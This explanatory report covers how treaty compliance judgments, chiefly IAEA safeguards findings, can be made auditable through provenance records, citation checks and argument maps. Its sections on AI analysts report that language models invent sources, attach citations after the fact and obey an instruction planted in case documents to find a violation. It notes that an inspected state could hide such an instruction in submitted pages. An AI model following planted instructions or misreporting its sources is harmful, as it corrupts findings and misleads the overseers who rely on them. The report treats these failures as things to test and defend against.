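# Auditable evidence for treaty compliance judgments that cannot be proved

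## Compliance questions that end in a judgment, and what an evidence bundle holds

A compliance judgment is a finding about whether a state has kept its obligations under a treaty. Some findings follow from counting and measuring. But where a state may have hidden something, the evidence is partial and fits more than one explanation, so the people responsible have to weigh it and decide. Intelligence analysts, lawyers, computer scientists and inspectors have each developed ways to present such a decision so that someone who took no part in it can see what it is based on and where it might be wrong.

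Nuclear inspection is arguably the richest field for studying these methods. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which are measures to check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires every member state without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had agreements in force on 30 June 2025. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* describes the agency's tools (inspections, measurements, cameras, seals, environmental samples) and how it handles a suspected violation. The agency's staff report the violation to a Board of Governors of 35 states, which can refer a finding of non-compliance to the UN Security Council, and the Council can impose sanctions.

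### The ledger and the hidden site

Much of the inspectors' work is bookkeeping. A state reports how much nuclear material it holds, receives and sends away, and inspectors compare the reports with what they measure on site. The central quantity is "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

In an invented example, a plutonium store starts the year with 100.0 kg, receives 30.0 kg and ships 25.0 kg, and should therefore hold 105.0 kg by the end. If inspectors measure 104.6 kg, then 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. The ledger passes if the limit for measurement error is 0.5 kg, because the gap is within that limit. For comparison, the agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made.

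Anyone can redo this sum, and so can a short program that contains no information about the state or the person who drew up the accounts. An output is a certificate if a simple mechanical check like this can confirm that it is correct. The standard example is a formal proof in mathematics. Finding the proof may take years, but a program can check it just by testing whether each line follows by a permitted rule, so the reader does not have to trust the author.

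A certificate covers only a narrow claim. The ledger check confirms the arithmetic and that the gap lies inside a limit that people chose beforehand. It does not establish whether the measurements were honest or whether the store was the only one. The check also needs inputs, and in Iran even the bookkeeping question became unanswerable without them. The IAEA (2026) told Iran in a letter of 29 January 2026 that, without declarations, reports and the access to verify them, it could not conclude that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. In June, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States put the unverified stock of highly enriched uranium at 440 kg in a joint statement to the Board, which the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) reproduces. They noted separately that the agency had outstanding concerns about undeclared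 material and activities.

Until the 1990s, according to the US Department of Energy, safeguards consisted almost entirely of checks on declared stocks. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors given intrusive powers by the Security Council uncovered an extensive weapons programme that Iraq had never declared. In 1992, discrepancies between North Korea's first declaration and the inspectors' findings led to the conclusion that the country was concealing an unknown quantity of plutonium. In 1995, the Board reaffirmed that comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all of a state's nuclear material, require the agency to verify that declarations are both correct and complete.

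Inspectors have no complete record against which to check whether a country has declared all its sites. If they find an undeclared site, they can take others to see it, so the finding can come close to a certificate. Concluding that no such site exists is a claim about every building, mine and basement in the country, including any that someone has taken trouble to hide. Suppose that analysts put the chance of a hidden site at 10% before a search, and that the search would find such a site 80% of the time if it existed. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2%. A better search lowers the figure, but only a search that cannot miss brings it to zero. The 10% and the 80% are themselves estimates, and two competent analysts may disagree about both. Someone then has to decide whether 2% is low enough, which depends on how much harm a mistake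 would do. The IAEA acknowledged this when it reported on Iraq in the 1990s, saying that some uncertainty is inevitable in any countrywide effort to prove the absence of things that are easy to conceal, and that how much of it to accept is a question of policy.

More searching does not turn a finding of no evidence into proof that there was no violation. By early 2003, the IAEA had conducted 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites in Iraq, including 21 sites it had never inspected before. Its director general reported that winter that inspectors had so far found no evidence of prohibited nuclear work, but he did not report that no such work existed.

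The agency words its yearly findings with the same caution. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, its staff must assess whether they have seen any indication that "in its judgement, would constitute a safeguards concern". If they have completed every evaluation and found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material and activities, they can draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. If they are still evaluating whether there are undeclared activities, they can conclude only that *declared* material did. The IAEA reported that in 2024 it drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. For 61 others, its conclusion covered only declared material. For 2025,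 Elbalad News' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* gives 75 and 63, out of 138. So for close to half of the states that grant the widest access, the agency had not yet determined by the end of the year whether their declarations were complete, though it was not accusing them of a violation.

### An invented case: the workshop

A small fictional case illustrates what such a judgment consists of. Inspectors find uranium particles in a workshop that the state never declared to the IAEA. They collected the particles by swipe sampling, in which an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth and a laboratory examines the cloth for traces too small to see. Three explanations are under consideration.

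- H1: the state secretly carried out uranium conversion in the workshop, the chemical processing that turns uranium concentrate into the compounds needed for later steps such as enrichment.
- H2: the particles are contamination from second-hand equipment that the workshop imported.
- H3: a laboratory mixed up its samples, and the particles never came from the workshop.

The inspectors have four items of evidence.

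- E1: the first swipe sample shows uranium particles.
- E2: a second laboratory confirms the particles on a separate sample.
- E3: a document from the equipment's supplier reports the same particles on the equipment.
- E4: satellite images show that someone removed soil from the site after the inspectors requested access.

Inspectors have found something in this case, but it still ends in a judgment. The laboratories can establish that uranium is on the cloth, but analysts must infer how it got into the workshop from four items that do not all support the same explanation. They can assign numbers to how well each item fits each explanation, but those numbers again depend partly on their own judgment.

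### The five parts of the bundle

An evidence bundle presents a compliance judgment in a form others can inspect. Its five parts are the sources, claims, inference steps, rival explanations considered and stated uncertainty. If an agency published only its conclusion, such as "The state carried out undeclared uranium conversion at the workshop," readers would have to accept or reject it on the agency's reputation.

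The sources are the two laboratory reports, the supplier's document and the dated satellite images, each kept as close to its raw state as possible. Each comes with its provenance, a record of who collected it, when and how, and what anyone has done to it since. A summary of a laboratory report cannot replace the report, because it already contains someone's interpretation.

Claims are statements that a reader can accept or deny one at a time. "The second sample contains uranium particles" is a claim, and so is the conclusion. Splitting the text into claims exposes sentences that assert more than they need to. H1, for instance, is about conversion, not weapons, and safeguards agreements do not require the agency to determine whether diverted material was meant for a bomb. A bundle may also end in the claim that no conclusion is possible. In 2024 the IAEA drew no conclusion for 15 states whose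 agreements still included an old protocol for small holdings of nuclear material, because that protocol limits what the agency can credibly establish.

An inference step is a single move from stated premises to a stated claim. In the workshop case, one step goes from "two laboratories found uranium particles on separate samples" to "the particles were in the workshop". Writing the step out on its own makes it easier to see a specific objection that a reader might miss in continuous prose. If the same inspector took both samples with the same contaminated kit, the conclusion could be wrong even if both laboratories were right.

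The rival explanations are those the analysts did not accept, listed with the reasons and any evidence that still supports them. A bundle that supports H1 has to include E3, which favours H2, and explain why E3 did not change the conclusion. The stated uncertainty covers how confident the analysts are and what would change their minds. Stating uncertainty is useful in practice. The IAEA reported to the Security Council that as of December 1998 it had no unresolved disarmament issues with Iraq in the nuclear field, although questions about the past programme remained. The agency had already allowed for those questions in its plan for long-term monitoring, so it could have put the plan into effect without waiting for perfect knowledge.

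A program can confirm some parts of a bundle, such as that a sum is right or that a file is identical to the one the laboratory signed, but it cannot confirm that the whole judgment is correct, because somebody has to decide how much the removed soil matters. Readers who disagree with the conclusion can still say which step they reject and continue the argument from there. However, states sometimes give the agency information in confidence, and they would stop doing so if a bundle showed all its sources to everyone.

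### Four questions for an auditor

An auditor is anyone who checks a bundle without having produced it, such as a colleague in the agency, a diplomat on the Board, or an expert hired by the accused state. The auditor's job is to answer four questions about the bundle. Is each source genuine? Does the bundle describe it accurately? Is it relevant to the conclusion? What does the bundle leave out?

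The supplier's document, E3, shows why genuineness comes first. If the workshop did carry out secret conversion, the state would have a strong reason to fabricate a document that gives the particles an innocent origin. An auditor would want the supplier's own copy, the date it was written, and some evidence that it existed before the inspectors arrived.

With the satellite images (E4), overstating what they show is probably a greater risk than their being inauthentic. They show soil at one date and a pit at a later one, so "Someone removed soil" is a fair description. "The state removed contaminated soil to hide its work" adds who removed the soil, what was in it and why, none of which the images show. These additions may be true, but they belong in the inference steps, where a reader can challenge them, rather than in the description of the source.

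Evidence can be genuine and accurately reported without helping to decide the question. The second laboratory's result, E2, is strong evidence against a mix-up at the first laboratory, but it barely helps distinguish secret conversion from contaminated equipment, since the particles would be on the cloth in either case. Adding a third and a fourth confirmation could make the bundle look stronger each time without helping an assessor choose between H1 and H2.

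Omission is the hardest to audit because the bundle doesn't show what was left out. Inspectors may have taken ten other swipes in the workshop that all came back clean. A customs record may show that the equipment arrived a year after the date on the supplier's document. An earlier tenant of the building may have used uranium lawfully, and nobody thought to list that as H4. To find omissions like these, an auditor needs something from outside the argument: a log of every sample taken, a list of every document the analysts read and set aside, or a second analyst who starts from the same files with the opposite suspicion.

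### What an AI analyst is

A good deal of this work is reading, and there is a lot to read. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports, from a video at the agency's November symposium, that in 2025 the IAEA collected nearly 1,000 samples, acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. There are also state declarations, trade records, scientific papers and news to read. The agency had about 270 inspectors around 2020.

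Here, an AI analyst is a language-model system that reads the sources and drafts the judgment. It does not take swipe samples or negotiate access, and the Board still makes any finding of non-compliance. AI can also be the object of inspection. A report by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, covers that case, in which inspectors examine a military drone to establish whether it contains AI and which functions that AI could control. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, a US webinar, covers both AI tools for analysing proliferation risks and the dangers of relying on them in security-sensitive work.

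The auditor's four questions apply to a machine's draft as they do to a person's. They are somewhat more urgent for a machine's because language models can cite documents that do not exist and restate a cautious source in stronger terms than its author used. Better models may make fewer such errors, but reading better does not supply evidence that nobody has collected. After its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, the IAEA went on analysing satellite images and other information for four years. It reached no conclusion about the country's compliance over that period because, in its director general's words, "no remote analysis can replace on-site inspection". An AI analyst assigned to the workshop before any visit would have had the satellite images and perhaps the supplier's document. The two swipe samples, which gave the reason to suspect the workshop of anything nuclear, would not have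 existed.

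## Tracing each statement back to raw data

To check whether a source is genuine and whether the bundle describes it accurately, an auditor has to trace a sentence in the report back to the source itself, which may be a page of a document, a photograph or an instrument reading. The supplier's document (E3) from the workshop case is a good example.

### One sentence and its source

Suppose the AI analyst's draft includes the sentence "The supplier found uranium particles on the equipment before shipping it." The citation should lead to an exact passage, such as the second paragraph on page 3, not just to a 40-page file. The passage might read, in translation, "Wipe tests on the unit gave readings consistent with uranium." That is weaker than the draft's claim, and it leaves out when the supplier did the tests. An auditor reading the passage would notice both problems within a minute.

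The auditor also needs the copy that the agency stored when it received the document, because the original may change or disappear, particularly if it was a web page. To make later alterations detectable, the agency calculates the copy's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. One common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters for a file of any length. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Anyone who holds the file can recalculate the hash and compare it with the agency's.

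A matching hash shows that the file is identical to the one that was originally hashed. It is worth little if someone who could swap the file could also swap the recorded hash, so someone else should keep a copy of the hash. If the agency hashed E3 on 4 May, the day it received the file, the hash also shows that E3 existed by then, but not that it existed before inspectors arrived in March. A hash that the supplier had deposited with a third party two years earlier would show that it did.

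For E3, the collection record might show that an official of the inspected state handed over the file on a memory stick, and that nobody at the agency has ever spoken to the supplier. The chain of custody then lists everyone who has held the item and the date of each handover. If the list has a two-day gap, someone could have substituted another file during that time.

The processing history lists what people and programs did to the content afterwards, such as scanning, text recognition, translation and summarising. Errors at these steps do not change the original's hash. If a text-recognition program drops a decimal point, the stored scan still matches its hash even though the sentence in the report is wrong.

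The trace for the swipe samples ends in a physical object, a cloth. A cloth can't be hashed, so inspectors depend on numbered, sealed bags and a signature at each handover. The laboratory can hash its raw detector counts, but it can state that "the sample contains uranium particles" only after applying a calibration and subtracting background readings. The trace therefore has to include those calculations and the version of the software that performed them.

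### A common format for provenance

Records like these are more useful if programs can read them regardless of which institution wrote them. *PROV-DM* (2013), a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a general format for such records, with three core types. An entity is, in Dublin Core's summary of the standard, "a physical, digital, or conceptual thing with fixed aspects". An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility for an entity or an activity. The model also covers derivations, which link an entity to the earlier ones it came from, and records when people created or used each entity.

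The history of E3 would take up four rows:

| Entity | Activity that produced it | Derived from | Agent responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper report | Wipe test and write-up | The equipment | Supplier's technician |
| Scanned file | Scanning | Paper report | Official of the inspected state |
| English text | Translation | Scanned file | Agency translator |
| Sentence in the draft | Drafting | English text | AI analyst, acting for a named human analyst |

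The weak point is fairly easy to find in this format. The only link between the supplier and the agency is a scan made by the party with the most to gain from a forgery. If E3 turns out to be forged, a program can also follow the derivations forward and list every sentence in the bundle that depends on it, including sentences whose writers had forgotten where their information came from.

PROV requires the aspects of an entity to be fixed, so a corrected translation is a new entity with its own row, and the earlier version stays in the record. A PROV record consists of assertions by whoever wrote it. A program can check that the record is consistent, for example that nobody translated a file before it existed, but it cannot check that the technician in the first row ever tested the equipment. PROV lets users record the provenance of the record itself, so an auditor can at least find out who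 made the assertion and when.

### Rules for intelligence analysts and human rights investigators

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, has issued written rules on how their reports must identify sources. The central one is Intelligence Community Directive 206 (ICD 206), *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. It requires every version of a covered report that an agency distributes to contain sourcing information, with limited exceptions. This information takes four forms: source reference citations, appended reference citations, source descriptors and source summary statements. Citations identify individual sources, descriptors add what a reader should know about a source's quality, and summary statements cover the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole.

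Descriptors are arguably the most useful part for a treaty body to borrow. ODNI's *ICD 203*, the companion directive on analytic standards, requires analysts to describe what affects a source's credibility, such as its accuracy, its completeness and possible deception. For E3, a one-line descriptor gives a reader more information than a file number would. It might read, "Commercial document, received through the inspected state; supplier not contacted; date of test unknown."

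ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) also directs agencies to give readers enough information to find and retrieve sources, subject to access rules, without listing sources exhaustively. Storing citations as structured data also lets the people who collect intelligence see how often analysts use it, according to an ODNI technical specification. A supplementary standard, signed on 2 December 2024, covers public and commercial information. According to Federal News Network, it extends to services that use AI, so an analyst who relies on one has to cite it in a standard way.

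ICD 206 is mainly about what the reader of a finished report sees. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, covers the earlier stages. It is a guide to using online material such as videos, posts and satellite images to investigate war crimes and human rights violations. It divides the work into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. Preservation comes before verification because a post may disappear before anyone has established whether it is authentic.

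The guide's standards follow from what courts accept. OHCHR notes that prosecutors and counsel must typically establish the authenticity and chain of custody of open-source material before a court will admit it, and that unsound collection makes material unreliable for establishing facts. The International Criminal Court's technical protocol for digital evidence requires each item to come with its chain of custody in chronological order, the identity of the source, and the original author and recipient, according to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*. An accused state's lawyers would raise the same points before the Board of Governors, even though the Board is not a court and has no such admission rule.

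### Three tests of a citation

A report can follow all of these rules on form and still have wrong citations. A language model's citations can fail in three ways, and each needs its own test: the source may not exist, it may not support the sentence, or the model may have reached its answer some other way and added a supporting source afterwards.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines when a citation is faithful. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and then uses them to write its answer. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful only if the document was also among those fetched and had a causal effect on the statement. The paper uses the term "post-rationalisation" for cases where a model already has an answer from its training and then looks for a document that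 agrees. The reader cannot distinguish this from a faithful citation, because the text and the citation are the same in both cases.

Researchers usually measure support with two numbers:

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need a source

A draft on the workshop might contain 10 statements that need a source, 8 of which have citations, 12 in all. An auditor opens every source and finds that 9 of the 12 citations support the statements they are attached to, a precision of 75%, and that 6 of the 10 statements have full support, a recall of 60%. A system that cited sources for only two statements, and got both right, would have 100% precision but 20% recall, so each measure is of little use without the other.

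Published scores also depend on the strictness of the judge, which is usually another language model. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) tells its judge to score a statement zero for recall if it needs a source and has none, as in the example above. For precision, though, a cited excerpt passes if it supports "some key points" of the statement. By that standard, E3 would pass as a source for "The supplier found uranium particles on the equipment before shipping it", even though it does not establish the date.

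### Sources that do not exist

Checking whether a cited source exists is the easiest test to automate. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 links from answers by ten systems dating from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not work, and 3% to 13% were dead and also had no saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The researchers classified this second group as invented, though the archive may have missed some pages that did exist. The two "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, had a higher rate of invented links (10.7%) than the eight models with simple web search (4.8%).

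This failure can largely be fixed. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks links and let them revise their answers, the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to below 1%. A smaller model with the same tool kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. The tool could not classify 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

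An inspection agency can check citations more easily than a web user can, because it can restrict the AI analyst to citing items in its own register, each with an identifier and a hash. A program can then reject any citation that does not match an entry, so an invented source never reaches a human reader.

### Sources that do not support the statement

Systematic testing of whether citations support the text goes back to ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues published in 2023. They had models answer questions with citations and automatically checked whether the cited passages supported each sentence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) still describes this approach as the standard way to compute citation recall. In 2025, SourceCheckup applied the idea to medical statements in chatbots' answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article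 on health misinformation, SourceCheckup found that working links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models that retrieve documents. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research averaged 111 supported citations per report, far more than any competitor, but a larger share of Perplexity's citations were accurate.

In 2026, language models still often cited working links that did not support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them write research reports on 130 questions. A program paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For all the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were relevant, but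 the share that supported the facts ranged from 39% to 77%.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

These figures may be somewhat too harsh. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant to source. The judge also scores a claim as unsupported when unsure. Neither rule explains the differences between models, though, since both applied to all of them.

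The sources supported a smaller share of the models' claims when the models searched more. Onweller and colleagues limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, which are individual searches and page visits. As the limit rose from 2 calls to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while links and relevance hardly changed. They suggest that models confuse facts from different pages as the pages accumulate. They give no margins of error for this experiment, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the decline is a concern for state evaluation, which involves much more material than a web search.

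Hirsch and colleagues studied where errors enter in three open-source research systems that divide the work among several language models. "Searchers" extract or summarise pages, "researchers" combine the results into notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. On 20 tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for the best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, and 28.5% and 7.1% for the other two. To assign each error to the step that caused it, Hirsch's team compared each component's output only with the input it had received. Their automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

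In AI-Q, verbatim excerpts from single documents were wrong 3.8% of the time, while 70.8% of the sampled sentences in notes that combined several documents had errors. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final report. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that nothing it had read supported, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. In the weakest system, the orchestrator repeatedly invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it. Another system sometimes cited its own intermediate notes instead of the documents. In the workshop case, that would be like citing an analyst's summary of the laboratory report and losing the report.

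On a larger set of 50 tasks, replacing AI-Q's notes with the original excerpts raised recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The gain in recall is not much larger than the margin of error, but it fits the error rates by component. A system should therefore keep the exact passage attached to each claim through every processing step, and write the final draft from passages instead of summaries.

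### Sources that the system did not use

Testing for reliance requires an experiment on the model. Wallat and colleagues took answers that Command R+, a model built for answering from documents, had given to real search queries. From each answer they picked a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it into another document where it had no context and supported nothing, and ran the query again. The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 55% to 57% when it was on the right topic or the model had already cited it for something else. The experiment could not measure what share of all citations are unfaithful, but it shows that a matching phrase is often enough for the model to cite a document.

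van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the inside of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to see what triggers a citation. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copied internal signals from one run into the other, and observed which of them changed the model's tendency to cite. An important trigger was the same name appearing in both the document and the question. By amplifying the components involved by 20%, they restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on whether the answers were right. This suggests that in this model the decision to cite is partly separate from the process that produces the answer. Larger models may work differently.

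A more direct test is to remove a source and see whether the answer changes. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on eleven leading models, using short factual questions with a user's suggested answer added to each. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it and gave the same answer at most once in four attempts without it. They told the models to name any information their answers depended on. Nine of the eleven named an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55% of cases, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. These rates may not apply to an AI analyst's sources, because the test used suggestions from a user rather than cited documents. After the researchers trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the results of such removals, its score rose from 0.49 to 0.86, on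 a scale where 0.50 is guessing.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026), the closest study to treaty work, tested legal reasoning in seven open-weight models. It gave them the facts of cases before US courts and the European Court of Human Rights, along with some contracts, and required them to name the legal authority behind their verdict. The models named the right one in 67% to 100% of outputs. The study then kept the facts and replaced the authority, for example asking about the ban on torture instead of the right to private life. For that pair of treaty articles, the verdict changed in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model, with only 30 cases per model. Some verdicts should stay the same, because a state can violate both articles or neither. Merely rewording the question also changed 14% to 23% of verdicts, so part of the apparent sensitivity to the law was noise.

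If the cited evidence supports a statement, it is debatable how much it matters whether the model relied on that evidence. A reader who opens E3 and finds that it supports the statement has good reason to believe the statement, however the model came to cite E3. But an auditor also wants to know whether the conclusion would change if E3 proved false. If the model concluded "probably contamination" because similar cases in its training data ended that way, withdrawing E3 would not change the conclusion, and the bundle would not contain the real reason. The same doubt applies to a model's written reasoning as a whole, which needs separate tests.

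The agency can run the removal test itself by having the AI analyst draft the judgment several times with E3 and several times without it, then comparing the conclusions. The test can miss a source's influence when sources overlap. The two laboratory results, E1 and E2, both show uranium, so removing either one may change nothing even if the judgment depends heavily on having at least one of them. Removing sources in every possible combination would solve this, but four sources have 15 combinations and 20 have over a million. In practice, analysts would have to remove only the groups of sources they suspect of overlapping.

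### Where the trace ends

Even a complete trace goes back only to the moment when somebody created or collected the source. In early 2003, the IAEA examined documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. That March, its director general told the Security Council that they were not authentic, which the agency had concluded by comparing their form, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. A flawless custody record starting on the day the documents changed hands would not have revealed the forgery. An authentic document can also be false. The supplier in the workshop case may really have written E3, but have been mistaken about the particles or paid to report them.

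The same limit applies to instruments. A camera can attach a digital signature to each image, which shows that the image came from that camera and that nobody changed it afterwards. But if someone puts a photograph of an empty room in front of the lens, the camera will sign that too. The satellite images in E4 can be authentic and still miss whatever happened between two passes or under a roof. Protection against these problems has to come from outside the data, such as from a seal on the camera housing, a second sensor of a different type, or an unannounced visit.

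A genuine document can also contain text that changes an AI analyst's verdict. Sadhu and colleagues added a sentence to the case facts instructing the model to find a violation whatever the facts were, and the five models they tested this way returned that verdict in 73% to 96% of cases. Some of those cases would have ended in a violation verdict anyway. An inspected state that supplies thousands of pages could easily hide a similar instruction in them, and the file containing it would pass every hash and custody check.

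A trace also doesn't reveal sources that the analysts chose not to cite. Suppose the bundle supports secret conversion (H1) and cites the two laboratory reports and the satellite images, but leaves out E3. Every source exists and every citation supports its statement, so precision and recall are both 100%. They would still be 100% if the analysts had left out five more documents that pointed to contamination. A log of everything the AI analyst opened would show that E3 was left out, but reviewers have to search independently for documents that nobody opened.

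## Argument maps that lay out the steps from evidence to conclusion

A trace links one sentence to one source, but the conclusion of a compliance judgment depends on several sources and usually on assumptions that appear in none of them. An argument map lays out these sources and assumptions, and the reasoning that connects them to the conclusion, as a diagram or a data structure. Each box holds one statement, and each arrow is an inference step. Each objection has its own box, with a line to the statement or step being disputed.

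### From trial charts to Toulmin's six roles

John Henry Wigmore, an American legal scholar, published a method for charting trial evidence in 1913. The analyst first writes a numbered list of every statement that matters, from what each witness said up to the fact in dispute. The chart shows each statement only by its number, with symbols that distinguish, for example, testimony from circumstantial evidence. Lines lead from each item to whatever it tends to prove, and further marks record how far the analyst believes each item. Wigmore conceded that the method could not show that the resulting belief was correct, only that the analyst had taken care to reach it rationally.

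The charts are hard to read without the list, and few lawyers took them up. Later tools for mapping arguments often use the roles the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin described in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system built on these roles and defines six of them. The claim is the statement at issue, and the grounds are the evidence for it. The warrant is the rule, often unstated, that makes the evidence relevant. Backing supports the warrant. A qualifier limits the claim's strength or scope, and a rebuttal gives conditions under which the claim may not hold. A rebuttal in this sense is a defeater, meaning a reason that would break an inference step or make its premise doubtful.

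### The map for H2

In the workshop case, H2 is the explanation that the particles are contamination from imported second-hand equipment. A small map for it could look like this:

| Role | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | The uranium particles in the workshop came from the second-hand equipment |
| Evidence | Two laboratories found uranium on swipes from the workshop (E1, E2); the supplier's wipe tests on the equipment "gave readings consistent with uranium" (E3) |
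| Warrant | If a machine carries uranium when it arrives, uranium found near it later came from the machine |
| Backing | Earlier cases in which laboratories traced particles to imported machines |
| Qualifier | Probably |
| Defeater | The supplier's test could not distinguish one kind of uranium from another, so the particles in the workshop may be different ones |

The warrant looks much weaker once it is written out. A workshop that carried out secret conversion could also have bought a contaminated machine, in which case E3 would be true but H2 would be false or at best incomplete. A reader of ordinary prose might miss this, because "the supplier reported uranium on the equipment" already sounds like an explanation.

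Inspectors can test the defeater by swiping the inside of the machine and having a laboratory compare the uranium isotopes there with those in the workshop. These isotopes are forms of uranium whose proportions vary with the material's origin and treatment. If the proportions match, the defeater becomes much weaker. If they clearly differ, H2 becomes very doubtful.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types of defeater, which differ in what they attack. An undercutting defeater, like the one in the table, attacks the step from evidence to claim without disputing the evidence. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence itself, for instance by giving reasons to think that E3 is a forgery. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. Inspectors would have one if they found the same particles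 in a drain that workers had sealed before the equipment arrived.

This map does not include the satellite images of removed soil (E4). They neither support H2 nor attack any particular step, but they fit H1, secret conversion, rather better than H2. Mapping a single explanation makes it easy to leave out such evidence. The usual remedy is to compare all the explanations in one matrix.

### Safety cases and Goal Structuring Notation

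Engineers probably have the longest experience of submitting structured arguments to an outside authority. In some industries, the operator of a hazardous installation has to present a safety case, which combines evidence such as test results with an argument that the system is safe enough to use. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA report, traces the idea to a British committee on workplace safety in the 1970s. The committee had observed that fixed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain therefore required operators to assess their own risks and justify their own precautions. The practice has since spread to offshore oil and gas, railways, defence, cars and some medical devices.

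Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s. Rectangles hold claims, called "goals", and circles hold items of evidence, called "solutions". Parallelograms hold "strategies", which explain how the author divided a goal into smaller ones. Rounded boxes hold context, such as definitions and operating conditions. Graydon and Holloway give an example whose top goal is that the designers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards. A context box refers to a list of 21 hazards, and the strategy is to argue about each hazard in turn.

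*Combining Software Evidence* (Weaver, Despotou and colleagues) describes two uses for a notation that maps arguments. Developers can see why they need each item of evidence, and reviewers can judge whether the set is complete. The second use is limited because a diagram can cover all 21 listed hazards when there are really 22. Similarly, a diagram can cover every building on a treaty body's list when the list omits one.

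Basic GSN has no symbol for an objection. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), safety engineers all question whether their arguments are valid, but they often leave those doubts implicit. Reviewers then have to think of the objections again and cannot tell which ones the engineers considered. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, with the reason for including it, its assumptions and its potential impact on the argument. For a dismissed defeater, the card should also explain the dismissal, which is the entry an auditor would want most. If the agency decided that the supplier's crude test did not matter, the bundle should contain the reason, so that a later reviewer can reopen the question when the facts change.

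### How doubt accumulates along a chain

The argument for H2 looks like a single step in the table, but it contains at least five:

1. E3 is a genuine report from the supplier.
2. The supplier was right that the equipment carried uranium.
3. The equipment in the report is the machine now in the workshop.
4. The particles on it were of the same kind as those in the workshop.
5. Particles spread from the machine to the surfaces that inspectors wiped.

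Analysts who are 95% confident in each step might feel about 95% confident in the whole, but the argument needs all five to hold. If the steps are independent, so that learning that one has failed tells the analyst nothing about the others, the confidence is the product:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

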